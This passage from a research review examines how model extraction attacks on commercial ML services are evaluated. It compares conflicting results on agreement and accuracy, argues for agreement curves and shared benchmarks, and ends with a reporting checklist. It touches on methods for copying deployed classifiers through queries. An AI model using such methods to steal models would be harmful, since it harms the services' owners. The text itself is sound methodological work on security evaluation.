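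| CloudLeak, an attack that queries with adversarial examples, and a basic attack on the same service and dataset | 81% agreement, 58% accuracy | 74% agreement, 66% accuracy |

Not all of these are real contradictions. In the rerun, MixMatch had only as many unlabelled images as labelled ones, whereas in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment it could learn from nearly all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a smaller gain is expected in the rerun. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier victim being a one-layer network, but a victim with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost certainly wasn't one. Jagielski and colleagues used small networks of this kind in separate experiments on recovering weights.

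The gains from active learning that Liang and colleagues quote from the earlier paper were already small and sometimes negative, so the rerun contradicts the claim that the method helps substantially more strongly than it contradicts the data. The comparison of architectures also tests a different claim. The earlier work found an advantage in matching the victim's architecture, which Liang and colleagues could not test because they did not know which architectures the services used.

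In the last row, the earlier attack has higher agreement but lower accuracy, so the two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders. The service and the dataset were the same, but CloudLeak's evaluation used synthetic test data, while Liang and colleagues held out a random fifth of the dataset for testing. They also trained their copy from random weights, and the service may have changed between the two evaluations. The rerun therefore does not show how much of the difference in results is due to the attack itself.

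Even within their paper, the same attack does not always get the same score. The basic attack, which queries with random examples from the dataset, appears as a reference in the experiments on both semi-supervised learning and adversarial queries. For Amazon's service and FER+, the figures were:

| Queries | Basic attack, semi-supervised experiment | Basic attack, adversarial experiment | Best result with adversarial queries |
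|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48.09% | 35.32% | 41.52% |
| 1,024 | 53.84% | 41.50% | 46.40% |
| 2,048 | 59.66% | 44.56% | 50.29% |

The two versions of the basic attack differ by 12 to 15 points at every budget. That gap is too consistent to be chance, so some setting other than the service, the dataset and the number of queries must have differed. The gap on RAFDB is similar, with 57.07% in one experiment and 45.94% in another, both with 2,048 queries.

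Adversarial queries improve agreement by about five or six points over the basic attack in the same experiment, but reduce it by about seven to nine points relative to the basic attack in the other experiment. The conclusion changes with the choice of baseline even though both tables come from one research group, so it can certainly change when the tables come from different groups. Comparisons within each experiment remain useful because the two attacks presumably shared whatever setting changed between experiments.

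DualCF compares five methods under conditions that are closer to equal. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained the copies for all five with the same architecture and settings. Their own two methods had the highest agreement with few queries, but the differences shrank as the number of queries grew. Testing only the largest number of queries could have made the methods look nearly equivalent.

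### Agreement curves

Oksuz and colleagues recommend avoiding this dependence on a single query budget by plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same agreement. Liang and colleagues' results with Microsoft's service and RAFDB show why measuring agreement at one budget is not enough.

| Queries | Random selection | Active learning |
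|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.74% | 76.45% |
| 2,048 | 79.28% | 79.17% |
| 4,096 | 81.76% | 82.02% |
| 6,144 | 82.74% | 82.93% |
| 8,192 | 83.20% | 84.00% |

Random selection is slightly ahead up to 2,048 queries, and active learning is ahead from 4,096. By interpolation, active learning reaches 82% agreement after about 4,100 queries, roughly a tenth fewer than the 4,600 or so that random selection needs. Most of the differences are close to the reported spread between runs, so the change in lead may be due to chance. The curves are still more informative than either endpoint, because they show that neither method has a large advantage at any budget tested.

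A curve also lets readers pick the query budget that matters to them. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which some practitioners said their deployed models allow fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. The ranking at 50,000 queries is irrelevant to someone running such a model. Curves from different papers still cannot be ranked together, though, because a curve does not remove differences in victims or data.

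### A common benchmark

Oksuz and colleagues also propose a benchmark that keeps the task and the attacker's other knowledge the same but offers several interfaces to the same victim model. One interface would return only labels, another would return scores, and others would return two kinds of explanation. Researchers could measure how much each kind of reply helps the attacker.

A shared benchmark would solve most of the problems above, because everyone would attack the same weights, use the same test inputs and count queries in the same way. But it would have to assume a particular kind of attacker. Researchers would then tune their methods to that attacker, and a high rank would show only that a method succeeds under those conditions. For example, a data-free attack, which is designed to work without real images, would look poor on a benchmark that supplied them.

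Researchers already favour a few settings. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 38 of the 47 papers they reviewed attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. They also report that an attack using random noise works on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 ones, so whether it appears successful depends on which of the two datasets is used.

Using several interfaces, as Oksuz and colleagues propose, answers part of the objection. Varying the attacker's data as well would answer more of it, but if each of the 24 combinations had its own ranking, most rankings would have very few entries. A workable compromise is for researchers to test any attacker they choose on a few shared victim models with public weights and fixed test inputs. Results for different attackers would still need separate rankings, but differences between victims, test sets and query counts would no longer make results harder to compare.

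A benchmark also needs someone to maintain it, whereas researchers can improve their reporting in their next paper. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the attacker, compare the attack with baselines that have the same knowledge, report both accuracy and agreement, and test the attack with one component removed at a time. Oksuz and colleagues list ten recommendations for attacks that use explanations, including testing the attack without the explanation while keeping everything else the same.

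### A minimal reporting list

Drawing on both sets of recommendations and the problems described above, a paper should report at least:

1. The formula for each measure, including whether it averages over inputs or classes.
2. The victim's architecture, training data, starting weights and test accuracy. For a commercial service, the dates of the queries and the full list of labels.
3. The attacker's data, its source, and its overlap with the victim's training data and with the test set.
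4. The form of the victim's replies.
5. The copy's architecture, starting weights and training settings, and how much tuning each competing attack received.
6. The test inputs and their number, with any change to a dataset's standard test set. For transfer rates, also the method and size of the alterations.
7. The test accuracy and label agreement of the copy, with the same figures for a model trained without the victim.
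8. Agreement at several numbers of queries, counting every request to the victim, including those for validation.
9. The rule for choosing the final checkpoint, and the data used to apply it.
10. The number of runs, what varied between them, and whether the spread is a standard deviation or a standard error.
11. The labels that victim and copy gave to each test input, as a file, so that other researchers can compute measures the paper left out and compare attacks on the same victim input by input.
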